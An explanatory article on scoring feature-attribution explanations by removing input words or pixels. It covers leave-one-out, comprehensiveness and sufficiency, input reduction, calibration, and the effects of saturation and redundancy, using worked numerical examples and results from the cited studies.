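# When explanations scored by changes in a model's prediction mislead

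## Scoring an explanation by how the prediction changes

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single decision of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its importance to that decision. If the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the parts are usually words, and the explanation is often a heat map with the most influential words in the strongest colour. Dozens of methods exist, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that all of them rely on assumptions. Each must define, for example, what it means for a feature to be absent.

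Many of these methods remove a word, run the model again and measure how far its confidence drops. Researchers also use this drop to grade explanations produced by any method. The law can require explanations to be accurate. A lender in the United States who refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that those reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, which is harder to establish when an opaque model did the scoring.

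### From logits to confidence

A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list. Its last step produces a raw score for each answer, the logit, which can be any number. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. For an input x and an answer y with logit z(y):

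f(y | x) = exp(z(y)) / (sum of exp(z) over all possible answers)

The model predicts the answer with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. For example, a hypothetical classifier might give the review "Dull plot, superb acting" a logit of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Since exp(2.2) is about 9 and exp(0) is 1, its confidence in "positive" is about 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90.

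The same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. With two answers, raising the difference between the logits from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the probability only from 0.98 to 0.99. The effect of a removal can therefore look large on one scale and small on the other. Sarpong and Commey define attributions on the logit, the standard grading formulas use the probability, and work on language models mostly uses the log probability.

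### Removing one word

Leave-one-out importance is the fall in confidence when one word goes missing. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write it as

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th word and y is the answer the model gave on the full input. The order of subtraction makes the importance positive when confidence falls. The answer y stays fixed throughout, even if a different answer overtakes it once the word has gone.

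Suppose the invented classifier adds a fixed amount to the "positive" logit for each word: 3.0 for "superb", 0.6 for "acting", 0 for "plot" and −1.4 for "dull". These add up to the 2.2 above, and removing a word subtracts its amount from the logit.

| Word removed | Probability of "positive" without it | Leave-one-out importance | Gradient approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
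| acting | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.97 | −0.07 | −0.13 |

Without "superb" the prediction flips to "negative". "Dull" has a negative importance because the model grows more confident when it goes.

An input of n words needs n extra runs of the model, one for each missing word. The last column comes from a shortcut. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the confidence changes as each of those numbers changes. Multiplying every number in the embedding by its gradient and adding up the products (the dot product) gives an estimate of what would happen if the whole embedding shrank to zero:

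g(xᵢ) ≈ embedding of xᵢ · gradient of f(y | x) with respect to that embedding

One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the estimate for every word at once. The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curve of the model's response with a straight line. In the invented classifier, the slope of that line is 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09 for each unit of logit, so "superb" gets 3.0 × 0.09 = 0.27. That is less than half its real effect, though the estimates still rank the words correctly. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the shortcut chose the same words for removal as the full calculation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that a straight-line estimate can understate the effect of a deletion, as it does for "superb".

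### Removing or keeping a group of words

An explanation often marks several words together as the evidence for a prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, proposed two scores for such a set of words R:

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without R)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | R alone)

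High comprehensiveness is good because removing the real evidence should weaken the prediction, while sufficiency should be low because the real evidence should support the prediction by itself. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high score means that the words were not sufficient, so some authors reverse the sign.

Suppose an explanation of the film review marks "superb" and "acting". Removing those words lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Keeping only those words raises the probability to 0.97, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07. Sufficiency is negative because the model is more confident on the marked words alone, without "dull", than on the whole review. An explanation that marked "dull" and "plot" would have the two scores swapped, with comprehensiveness of −0.07 and sufficiency of 0.70.

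Attribution methods usually return a number for every word and no marked set, so somebody has to decide where to cut. DeYoung and colleagues took as many top-scoring words as people had marked on average for the dataset. In a second version they averaged the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. They also scored words at random for comparison, because a raw value means little without a reference point. On a collection of real film reviews the averaged version gave these results:

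| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the input | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention, the weights with which the network combines words | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The gradient does better than attention on the first score and worse on the second. Shanklin and colleagues proved that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger open language model with 70 billion parameters, where one method came first on a variant of comprehensiveness but not on the matching variant of sufficiency.

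### Making an explanation and grading one

The scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers still dispute how much faithfulness requires. It is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model reached it.

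Nobody can directly check whether an explanation is faithful, because that would require a record of the model's true reasoning, and anyone who had that record would not need the explanation. Evidence marked by people cannot replace the record, since the model may have reached its answer in another way. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions about a text. When they blanked out the questions, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. A faithful explanation of those answers might well give the question little weight, though any human annotator would call it essential.

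Researchers usually address this problem with removal tests. A heat map marks some words as more important than others, and a researcher can test this by erasing those words and checking how the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumes the parts of an input contribute independently of one another.

It also means that the same quantity does two jobs. Leave-one-out uses the change in confidence to make an explanation, and comprehensiveness uses it to grade one. When the explanation marks a single word, the two are the same number: leave-one-out puts "superb" first with 0.59, and marking "superb" earns a comprehensiveness of 0.59. No rival method can do better with one word, because leave-one-out ranks the words by the grade itself. (A method can go further still and search for whatever set of words gets the best grade.)

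Ju and colleagues object that such a test measures the similarity between two attribution methods, not faithfulness. They compared three methods on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over the words that BERT rates as likely substitutes, and HEDGE covers the rest of the sentence with padding symbols. Each method did best on the test that altered the text in the same way it does. When the test deleted words, leave-one-out scored 0.541, Marg 0.477 and HEDGE 0.466 (higher is better in all these tests). When the test put in likely substitutes, Marg scored 0.391 and leave-one-out 0.378. HEDGE came last again, so Ju and colleagues designed a test around padding symbols, on which HEDGE scored 0.978 and the other two scored 0.935 and 0.928.

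Still, the circularity is only partial. Many methods, including attention, don't use the change in confidence, so their grades carry some independent information. Even a method that does use it can do badly if it scores words one at a time and the test removes them in groups. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) includes a method that replaces each sentence of a prompt in turn with end-of-text tokens and records how far the probability of the model's output drops. The paper's tests make the same replacement, but they start with the sentence ranked most important and keep earlier replacements in place. On maths problems with the smallest Llama 3 model used, the plain form of this method got the worst grade of the five methods compared on both tests.

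### Where these scores are in use

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a removal procedure for writing the notices sent to people refused credit. The procedure swaps groups of related facts about the applicant, such as several measures of credit history, for those of an approved reference profile. It averages the effect of each swap over every possible order of swaps, and names the groups with the largest effects as the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way is equivalent to ranking notices by a particular faithfulness score.

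Most of the current activity concerns language models. A language model is in effect a classifier that runs again and again, each time choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and because that product becomes tiny, researchers work with its logarithm. They often want to know which of the documents in a prompt led to the response, a task that goes by the name of context attribution. The drop in likelihood on removing a passage is the dominant approach, according to *Cited but Unused* (2026). The formula in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) is leave-one-out with logarithms:

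score of a passage = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the passage)

A score of 0.69 means that the response becomes half as likely when the passage goes.

Long prompts require many runs of the model. Liaw and colleagues estimate the leave-one-out values of all tokens with far fewer. They treat each token as able to fade gradually from present to absent, and expand the model's score as a Taylor series in the amount of fading. The first-order term is the gradient, which one backward pass computes exactly. They estimate the higher-order terms by differentiating the gradient along random directions and averaging the results. Where a token's estimate is likely to remain poor, they run the model without that token. If the terms of the series shrink fast enough, the number of runs depends on the precision wanted and not on the length of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B,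 a small open model, the terms shrank in a way consistent with that condition. Liaw and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant factor, no method with the same kind of access to the model can use fewer runs than theirs.

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) replace the token instead of deleting it. They average the response's probability over every token that could have appeared in that place, weighting each by how probable it is. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with the original token and this average. A negative score means the response was less probable with the original token than on average, which suggests that another token would have worked better. They found a token with a negative score inside the word "Passage" in a prompt that a small Llama model had answered with a garbled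 reply, although the question was simple. When they changed the word to "Sentence", the reply became coherent.

For generated text, someone must also choose what the score should explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The three French words before "noir" help to predict it, while the English "black" accounts for its meaning, so the right attribution depends on what one wants to explain. Across 120 questions put to one model, a gradient-based method gave 29% of the importance to the model's own earlier tokens and 25% to the question. Nguyen argues that it would be a mistake to read such a result as a finding about the prompt. To grade an explanation, Nguyen recommends altering only the tokens it covers and re-scoring the original response, because explaining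 a new response would be a different task.

The grading formulas are also used on language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies a "disruption" test and a "recovery" test to models of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, but they set embeddings to zero instead of deleting words. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply leave-one-out to AI agents, which act over many steps and use outside tools. They treat each step, such as a user's instruction or a tool's output, as a feature, and try to find the step behind a given action. They collected more than 1,300 records of agents' steps, with the responsible step marked in each, and used leave-one-out as one of two baseline methods for locating it.

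## Confident predictions from inputs that mean nothing to people

Feng and colleagues deleted the low-scoring words in heat maps for three language tasks. If those words really were unimportant, the evidence for the prediction should have remained. Often only a word or two was left, and the fragment made no sense to people, yet the models gave the same answers with about the same confidence.

### Deleting the least important words

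The procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its answer.
2. Estimate the importance of every word with the gradient shortcut.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
4. If the answer is still the same, return to step 2 with the shorter input. If it has changed, undo the last deletion and stop.

The procedure does not use the correct answer. It keeps the model's answer the same, so the model is exactly as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals.

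Feng and colleagues shortened only one of the two inputs in each task. In SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, they shortened the question. In SNLI, where it decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, they shortened the hypothesis. In VQA, where it answers a question about a picture, they shortened the question.

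| Task | Original text | Reduced text | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? | did | Colorado Springs experiments | 0.78 → 0.91 |
| SNLI | Two man is dancing on the street | dancing | contradiction | 0.977 → 0.706 |
| VQA | What color is the flower? | flower? | yellow | 0.827 → 0.819 |

In the first example, the paragraph says that John Jacob Astor gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The model answers correctly from "did" alone, though nobody could work out the question from that word. An explanation that marked "did" as the evidence would still score very well, with a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13 (lower is better).

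Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can end too early, since a different order of deletions might lead to a shorter text. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several orders of deletion at once. At each step it tries deleting each of the five least important words. It tries fewer as the text shrinks, and at four words it tries only the least important one. The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. Confidence fell slightly in SQuAD and SNLI and rose in VQA.

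In one example, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the paragraph names the practice grounds of two football teams. "Broncos" had the lowest gradient-based importance score, so it was removed first. Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. The model predicts the start and end of the answer separately, and its confidence went from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end. Both figures were still at least 0.90 when the question had been reduced to "Where did practice Super?" They fell to 0.40 and 0.50 only after "Where" was removed, and the answer was still correct.

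Feng and colleagues don't blame leave-one-out for this example. The model did neglect "Broncos", so a heat map that left the word pale would be accurate and would reveal the fault. But if a model starts to neglect a necessary word only after a few others have been removed, the heat map of the full question doesn't show the problem.

### Could people answer from the fragments?

Feng and colleagues gave one group of crowd workers 200 correctly answered examples from each task and gave another group the reduced versions of the same examples. In a second experiment, workers saw an original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

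| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Chose the reduced version over the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, hypothesis follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

All figures are percentages except the SQuAD accuracies, which are F1 scores (a measure of how much the worker's answer overlaps with the right one). In the last column, 50 means people had no preference. Most values are close to 50; VQA is the clearest exception.

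People's accuracy fell sharply on SQuAD and on hypotheses that follow from the first sentence, but only slightly when the right answer was "neither". They may simply choose "neither" when a hypothesis is too short to understand. The result for contradictions is harder to attribute to chance, and some of those fragments may have kept a little meaning.

### Heat maps that shift

Input reduction also showed that importance rankings can be unstable. One SQuAD question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After input reduction removed "contest", leave-one-out rated "advertisement" as the most important word. The next step removed only the lowest-scoring word and left the prediction unchanged, but "advertisement" became the least important word.

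Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Write f for the confidence on the full text, f₋ᵢ for the confidence without word i, and f₋ᵢⱼ for the confidence without both i and j. The importance of word i is f − f₋ᵢ at first, and f₋ⱼ − f₋ᵢⱼ once word j has gone. If j was unimportant, f₋ⱼ is the same as f, and the importance of word i has changed by

(f₋ⱼ − f₋ᵢⱼ) − (f − f₋ᵢ) = f₋ᵢ − f₋ᵢⱼ

The right-hand side is the importance of j in a text that already lacks i. A word can have no effect on the model's confidence when the text is complete but a large effect once another word is missing. Deleting that word from the complete text then changes the heat map but not the confidence.

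Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. The gradient measures first-order sensitivity, while second-order sensitivity is how fast the gradient itself changes. A model can have little of one and a lot of the other. The invented film-review classifier adds up separate contributions from the words, as a heat map suggests, but most neural networks combine words in more complicated ways. Other researchers had already made heat maps of images shift by searching for alterations that would do so, but here the shift happened without any such search.

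### Images with 95% of their pixels missing

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied a similar procedure to images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They blanked out one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced the model's confidence least. They call the last remaining pixels a sufficient input subset if those pixels alone are enough to reach a set confidence, such as 0.99. For larger images, they used the gradient to blank out many pixels at once.

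Carter and colleagues first used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds. Three types of network needed, on average, fewer than 5% of an image's pixels to be 99% confident. The researchers then reduced every image to the 5% of pixels that remained longest and measured accuracy. They also trained new networks only on these reduced images.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
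|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | 5% of pixels, selected | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full | 5% of pixels, random | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 5% of pixels, selected | 5% of pixels, selected | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| 5% of pixels, random | 5% of pixels, random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The networks trained on full images were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the whole picture, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 images showing only the selected pixels got 19.2% right. Guessing would give 10%, and people get roughly 94% right on the full pictures.

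ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, gave similar results. A standard network needed only about 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels were near the border rather than on the object. They traced the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light.

Carter and colleagues use "overinterpretation" to mean strong confidence when the input has no feature that people would recognise as evidence. They also found that the networks needed fewer pixels to reach the same confidence on images they misclassified than on images they classified correctly. This is surprising because the networks were less confident on the misclassified images to begin with. It suggests that reliance on sparse patterns is associated with mistakes.

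### Overconfidence or a real pattern

A model can make a confident prediction from an input that means nothing to people for two reasons. It may be overconfident because it never learned to be unsure about inputs that contain no evidence. Or the input may contain evidence that people cannot see, such as a statistical pattern that runs through the dataset.

Feng and colleagues attribute these predictions mainly to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer and includes no examples that lack one. They tested whether training for too long causes the problem, but input reduction gave similar results on versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training. After they fine-tuned the models to be unsure on reduced inputs, input reduction left longer and more sensible fragments, which fits their account.

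Carter and colleagues designed the retraining experiment to test for overconfidence. A new network cannot classify new images from pixels that carry no information, however confident it is. The retrained networks were almost as accurate as the originals, so Carter and colleagues concluded that the pixels contain real patterns of the dataset. However, the original network used the whole picture to select pixels that supported its own prediction, for test images as well as training images. The positions of the selected pixels could therefore indicate the class even if their colours did not. This objection does not apply to the networks trained on random pixels, because random positions carry no information about the class. Those networks still reached about 50% accuracy, five times better than guessing. Very sparse pixels therefore do carry information about the class, though the experiment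 may overstate how much.

Text datasets contain such patterns too. People wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, and contradictions often contain words such as "nobody" or "sleeping". Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) note in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* that models trained on the hypotheses alone do much better than always choosing the most common answer. A hypothesis reduced to "dancing" may therefore reflect a real but superficial regularity. When Feng and colleagues fed reduced SNLI hypotheses to a model of a different design, it gave the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which a pattern in the data explains more easily than a quirk of one network. But in CIFAR-10, networks trained on full images reached only 26 to 29% accuracy on the pixels selected from another network. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the dataset contains many patterns and that different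 networks rely on different ones.

For question answering, neither cause seems to be enough. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, examined poor calibration, lack of pretraining and biased data as possible explanations. They found that the reduced questions worked across models with different random starting points, designs and pretraining, and across subject areas. A peculiarity of a single dataset would probably not transfer so widely. Training models to be less confident on the reduced questions did not improve their performance on new kinds of data. The models may rely heavily on the passage, since Ju and colleagues' model kept most of its answers when the questions were blanked out.

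How to interpret a removal score depends on why the model is confident. If the model relies on a hidden pattern, a score that gives high importance to strange pixels accurately describes a flawed model, and whether people should accept it as an explanation is a separate question. If the model is merely overconfident, its confidence no longer tracks how much evidence is left. Removing the word "Broncos" destroyed the evidence, yet the prediction hardly changed.

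### Calibration and temperature

If overconfidence is the trouble, correcting the confidence ought to help. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right:

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions by similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

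The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Researchers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the right answers on examples the model did not train on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this simple method was often the most effective of those they compared. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) reported in *Calibrate to Interpret* that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a 100-class image classifier from 0.20 to 0.04.

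In a model with two possible answers, however, temperature scaling cannot change which words leave-one-out ranks highest. Let d be the lead of the predicted answer's logit over the other one. The confidence is then

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

which rises with d for every positive T. The confidence on the full text is the same for every word, so the order of the words depends only on the confidence without each of them, and the word whose removal leaves the smallest d comes first whatever the temperature. In the film review, setting T to 2 lowers the importance of "superb" from 0.59 to 0.35 and of "acting" from 0.07 to 0.06, while "plot" stays at 0 and "dull" goes from −0.07 to −0.11. The words remain in the same order.

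Wallace and colleagues tested temperature scaling with leave-one-out and saw no improvement in the heat maps. They explain that a single temperature lowers the confidence on full and shortened texts alike, so it doesn't help to pick out the influential words. Their heat maps came from a dataset with two classes, positive and negative. The order of the words could not have changed there, so the test says little about calibration in other settings. (Their own remedy replaces confidence with conformity, the support a prediction has among similar training examples.)

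With three or more answers, changing the temperature T can change the order in which words rank by importance. Suppose that removing word A leaves the predicted answer's logit 2 ahead of both rivals, and removing word B leaves it 1 ahead of one rival and 10 ahead of the other. At T = 1, the confidence is 0.79 without A and 0.73 without B, so B ranks as more important because removing it leaves the confidence lower. At T = 2, the confidence is 0.58 without A and 0.62 without B, so A ranks as more important. A higher temperature gives more weight to the number of rivals whose logits remain close to the predicted answer's.

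### Studies in which calibration helped

Scafarto and colleagues did find that calibration improved explanations, using images in 100 to 200 classes. They compared four explanation methods before and after calibration. The two that alter the picture and measure the change in confidence improved most, while the two that use gradients changed little. They measured improvement by how quickly the confidence fell as they removed the pixels ranked most important, after rescaling every curve to start at 1. This is another removal test, and it used the calibrated confidence to grade explanations made from the calibrated confidence. Removing randomly chosen pixels gave similar curves before and after calibration, which makes it less likely that the rescaling alone produced the gain.

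A model can be well calibrated on ordinary inputs and badly calibrated on inputs with parts missing. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured both. They also proved that when a model has only some of its features, the apparent usefulness of those features breaks down into three parts:

apparent usefulness = bias of the prediction with everything removed + information about the right answer − calibration error

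Apparent usefulness here means how much the features reduce the model's average error, compared with an input in which all features have been replaced. Two sets of features may carry the same information but score differently because the model is worse calibrated on one of them.

ReCalX groups inputs by the share of features removed and fits a separate temperature for each group, instead of one for all inputs. For each group, it uses 200 examples with ten altered copies of each. Each temperature is positive, so the predicted answers stay the same. The worst calibration errors across the shares removed are below (lower is better).

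| Model and data | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, images | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, images | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Simple network, credit data | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |

A single temperature fitted to intact inputs improved the first model but made the other two worse. ReCalX improved every model in the main experiments, though it reduced the worst error of one network on the credit data by only 7%.

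Lower calibration error does not by itself make an explanation more faithful, so Decker and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked features from the data and trained new models. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the error by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. This test does not rely on the original model's confidence, but it measures which features are useful to a newly trained model, and the original model may have used others. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared heat maps with the parts of a picture that people attend to. For one network, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240, which is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness.

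They also give a mathematical limit on how far poor calibration can distort the explanation of a single prediction, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. At a probability of 95%, it allows an average squared error of at least 4.9 per feature. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, lie between −1 and 1 when they explain a probability, so the squared difference between two of them can never exceed 4.

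It is also unclear how much ReCalX would improve leave-one-out explanations of text, because every single-word deletion removes the same share of the input and all the shortened texts therefore receive the same temperature. In a two-answer model, the words would again keep their order of importance. ReCalX could help more when an explanation combines deletions of many sizes, as Shapley values do. Decker and colleagues tested it on images and tables of data, not on text. Better calibration also does not necessarily bring better explanations. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites a result by Tropeano and colleagues that calibration and faithfulness change independently when engineers prune a network (remove some of its connections to make it smaller).

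### Language models with missing information

The models that answered "did" are long obsolete, but the first generation of pretrained language models still had the problem. In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hid 80% of the input in tasks such as code search, and BERT kept more than 90% of its performance.

Researchers now shorten the prompts of much larger models, mostly to save computing time. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that in prompts with a few worked examples, an average of 65.3% of the characters could be removed without changing the content of the output. The share was highest for the largest models, reaching 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) has a related aim but requires the shortened prompt to remain natural language. A short prompt that works does not in itself indicate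 a problem, because people may not have needed the deleted text either. The 2018 result was disturbing because people could no longer answer from the shortened inputs.

A closer parallel is a question that is missing necessary facts. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some were maths and science problems from well-known tests, with everything before the final question deleted. A word problem about a shopping trip might become just "How much money does she have left?" The right response is to say that information is missing.

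No model reliably declined to answer unanswerable problems, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse than the models they were built from. In two such pairs, the rate of correctly declining fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but it declined no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. A system prompt that described when not to answer helped both kinds of model.

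The comparison with input reduction has two limits. First, Kirichenko and colleagues judged the text of each answer, not the probability the model gave it, and a model can give a definite answer with low confidence. They used another language model as the judge, which agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. Second, the models tested, which include GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

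When Kirichenko and colleagues judged the reasoning before the answer as well, they found more expressions of uncertainty, but the final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but that their answers often don't reflect this. If so, a score that uses only the final answer misses a change that the deletion caused inside the model.

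Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, conclude that removal tests do not suit language models. They cite earlier findings that these models may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed. Their explanation is that a language model can ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, which is different from overconfidence or patterns in a benchmark. This could also affect the problems with deleted facts, since they come from public tests that a model may have partly memorised. Even so, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that a removal test can reveal something here. If an explanation attributes a prediction to certain words, and the prediction stays the same without them, the explanation may well be wrong.

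Direct measurements of probability show that models are overconfident even on complete questions. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers added the words "So, the answer is" and read off the probability of each option. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.19 to 0.42. The worst model, Nemotron, was right 51% of the time.

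They then looked for phrases in the reasoning that tend to appear with high or low confidence. Some phrases that sound hesitant to people, such as "options hmm", appeared with higher confidence. To test whether such phrases cause overconfidence, they told the models to avoid them, and the calibration error fell in six of the seven models. But telling the models to use the phrases also lowered the error in five of the seven. In the small Phi-4 model, the error fell from 0.285 to 0.128 with the first instruction and to 0.132 with the second, so much of the effect may come from adding any instruction at all.

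## Real causes that leave the prediction unchanged

Removing "Broncos" hardly changed the model's confidence because the model had neglected the word. But confidence can also stay the same when the model does use the missing word, usually because of saturation or redundancy. In saturation, confidence is so close to its limit that a large change in the logits barely affects it. In redundancy, the remaining words are enough for the same prediction. Redundancy is one kind of interaction, in which a word's effect depends on which other words are present.

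### When confidence is close to its limit

Take a model with two possible answers and a word whose removal always lowers one answer's lead over the other by 2 logits.

| Logit lead before → after | Fall in confidence | Fall in log probability | Fall in logit lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 1 → −1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 2 |
| −4 → −6 | 0.016 | 1.98 | 2 |

The word has the same effect on the lead in every row, yet measured by confidence it looks about 30 times as important when the lead starts at 1 as when it starts at 6. Log probabilities correct this when the probability is low but help little when the model is nearly certain, so the usual context-attribution formula gives a low score to a passage that supports an answer the model is already sure of.

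Logits avoid the problem, but a single logit can mislead in another way. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a removal that lowered every logit by 2 would look important but change no probability. The difference between the answer's logit and a rival answer's logit avoids this error. Nguyen treats the choice of score as part of the question an attribution answers, which seems right here. A fall of 0.016 correctly measures how much the confidence depends on that one word, but it is a poor measure of how much the word contributed.

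### Three words that are each enough

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 if a review contains at least one of the words "superb", "moving" and "funny", and 0.50 if it contains none. A review has all three. Removing any one of them leaves the probability at 0.80, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of zero, but removing all three lowers the probability by 0.30. Switching to logits doesn't help, because removing one word doesn't change the logits either.

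Saturation can look like redundancy if one measures only the confidence. If each of the three words added 3 to the logit lead, removing one would lower the lead from 9 to 6, but the confidence only from 0.9999 to 0.9975. If the lead doesn't change, the word is either redundant or unused, and only removing it together with other words can show which.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, share the effect out differently. Imagine adding the words to an empty review one at a time and recording how much each raises the confidence. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

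Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [f(words before i, and i) − f(words before i)]

In this example, whichever word is added first raises the confidence by 0.30, and the other two don't change it. Each word comes first in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.10, a third of the total.

The opposite interaction occurs when a prediction depends on two words appearing together. Suppose another classifier gives "positive" 0.80 if a review contains both "five" and "stars", and 0.50 otherwise. Removing either word lowers the confidence by 0.30, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.60, twice the effect of removing both. The last row below adds a classifier in which three words each contribute 0.10 independently.

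| Case | Leave-one-out, each word | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Effect of removing all | Shapley value, each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words, each sufficient | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Two words, both necessary | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Three independent words | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

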